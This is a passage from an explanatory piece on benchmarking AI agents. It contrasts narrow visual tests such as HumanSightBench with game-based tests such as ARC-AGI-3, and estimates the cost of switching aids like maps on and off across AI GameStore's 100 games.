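Failures on narrower tests are easier to explain but reveal less about real use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) consists of 2,876 short visual questions that people find easy, and it is intended to test a prerequisite for reliable visual assistance, not the reliability of a whole system. A model could answer all of them and still fail the maze because it forgets where the doors are, while a model that fails many of them might still do well at work that never requires it to count overlapping shapes.

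ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, avoids games that only scale up a single rule. The difficulty is meant to come from combining rules that the player has learned along the way. Much real work is like this, but it means that a loss has many possible causes. The benchmark does rule out some of them by removing demands such as language, cultural knowledge and fast reactions.

Switching aids on and off within a rich game is a good compromise, because the agent still has to play the whole game. The main drawback is the number of runs it takes. Three aids have eight on-off combinations, so testing one model three times per combination on each of AI GameStore's 100 games would take 2,400 episodes. At 20 minutes each, that is 800 hours of play, although many episodes can run at the same time. Experimenters can reduce the work by using a capability profile to choose which aid to try first. For an agent with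 a low memory average, they could start with a map and test it only on the eight to eleven games that demand memory, plus a similar number that don't.
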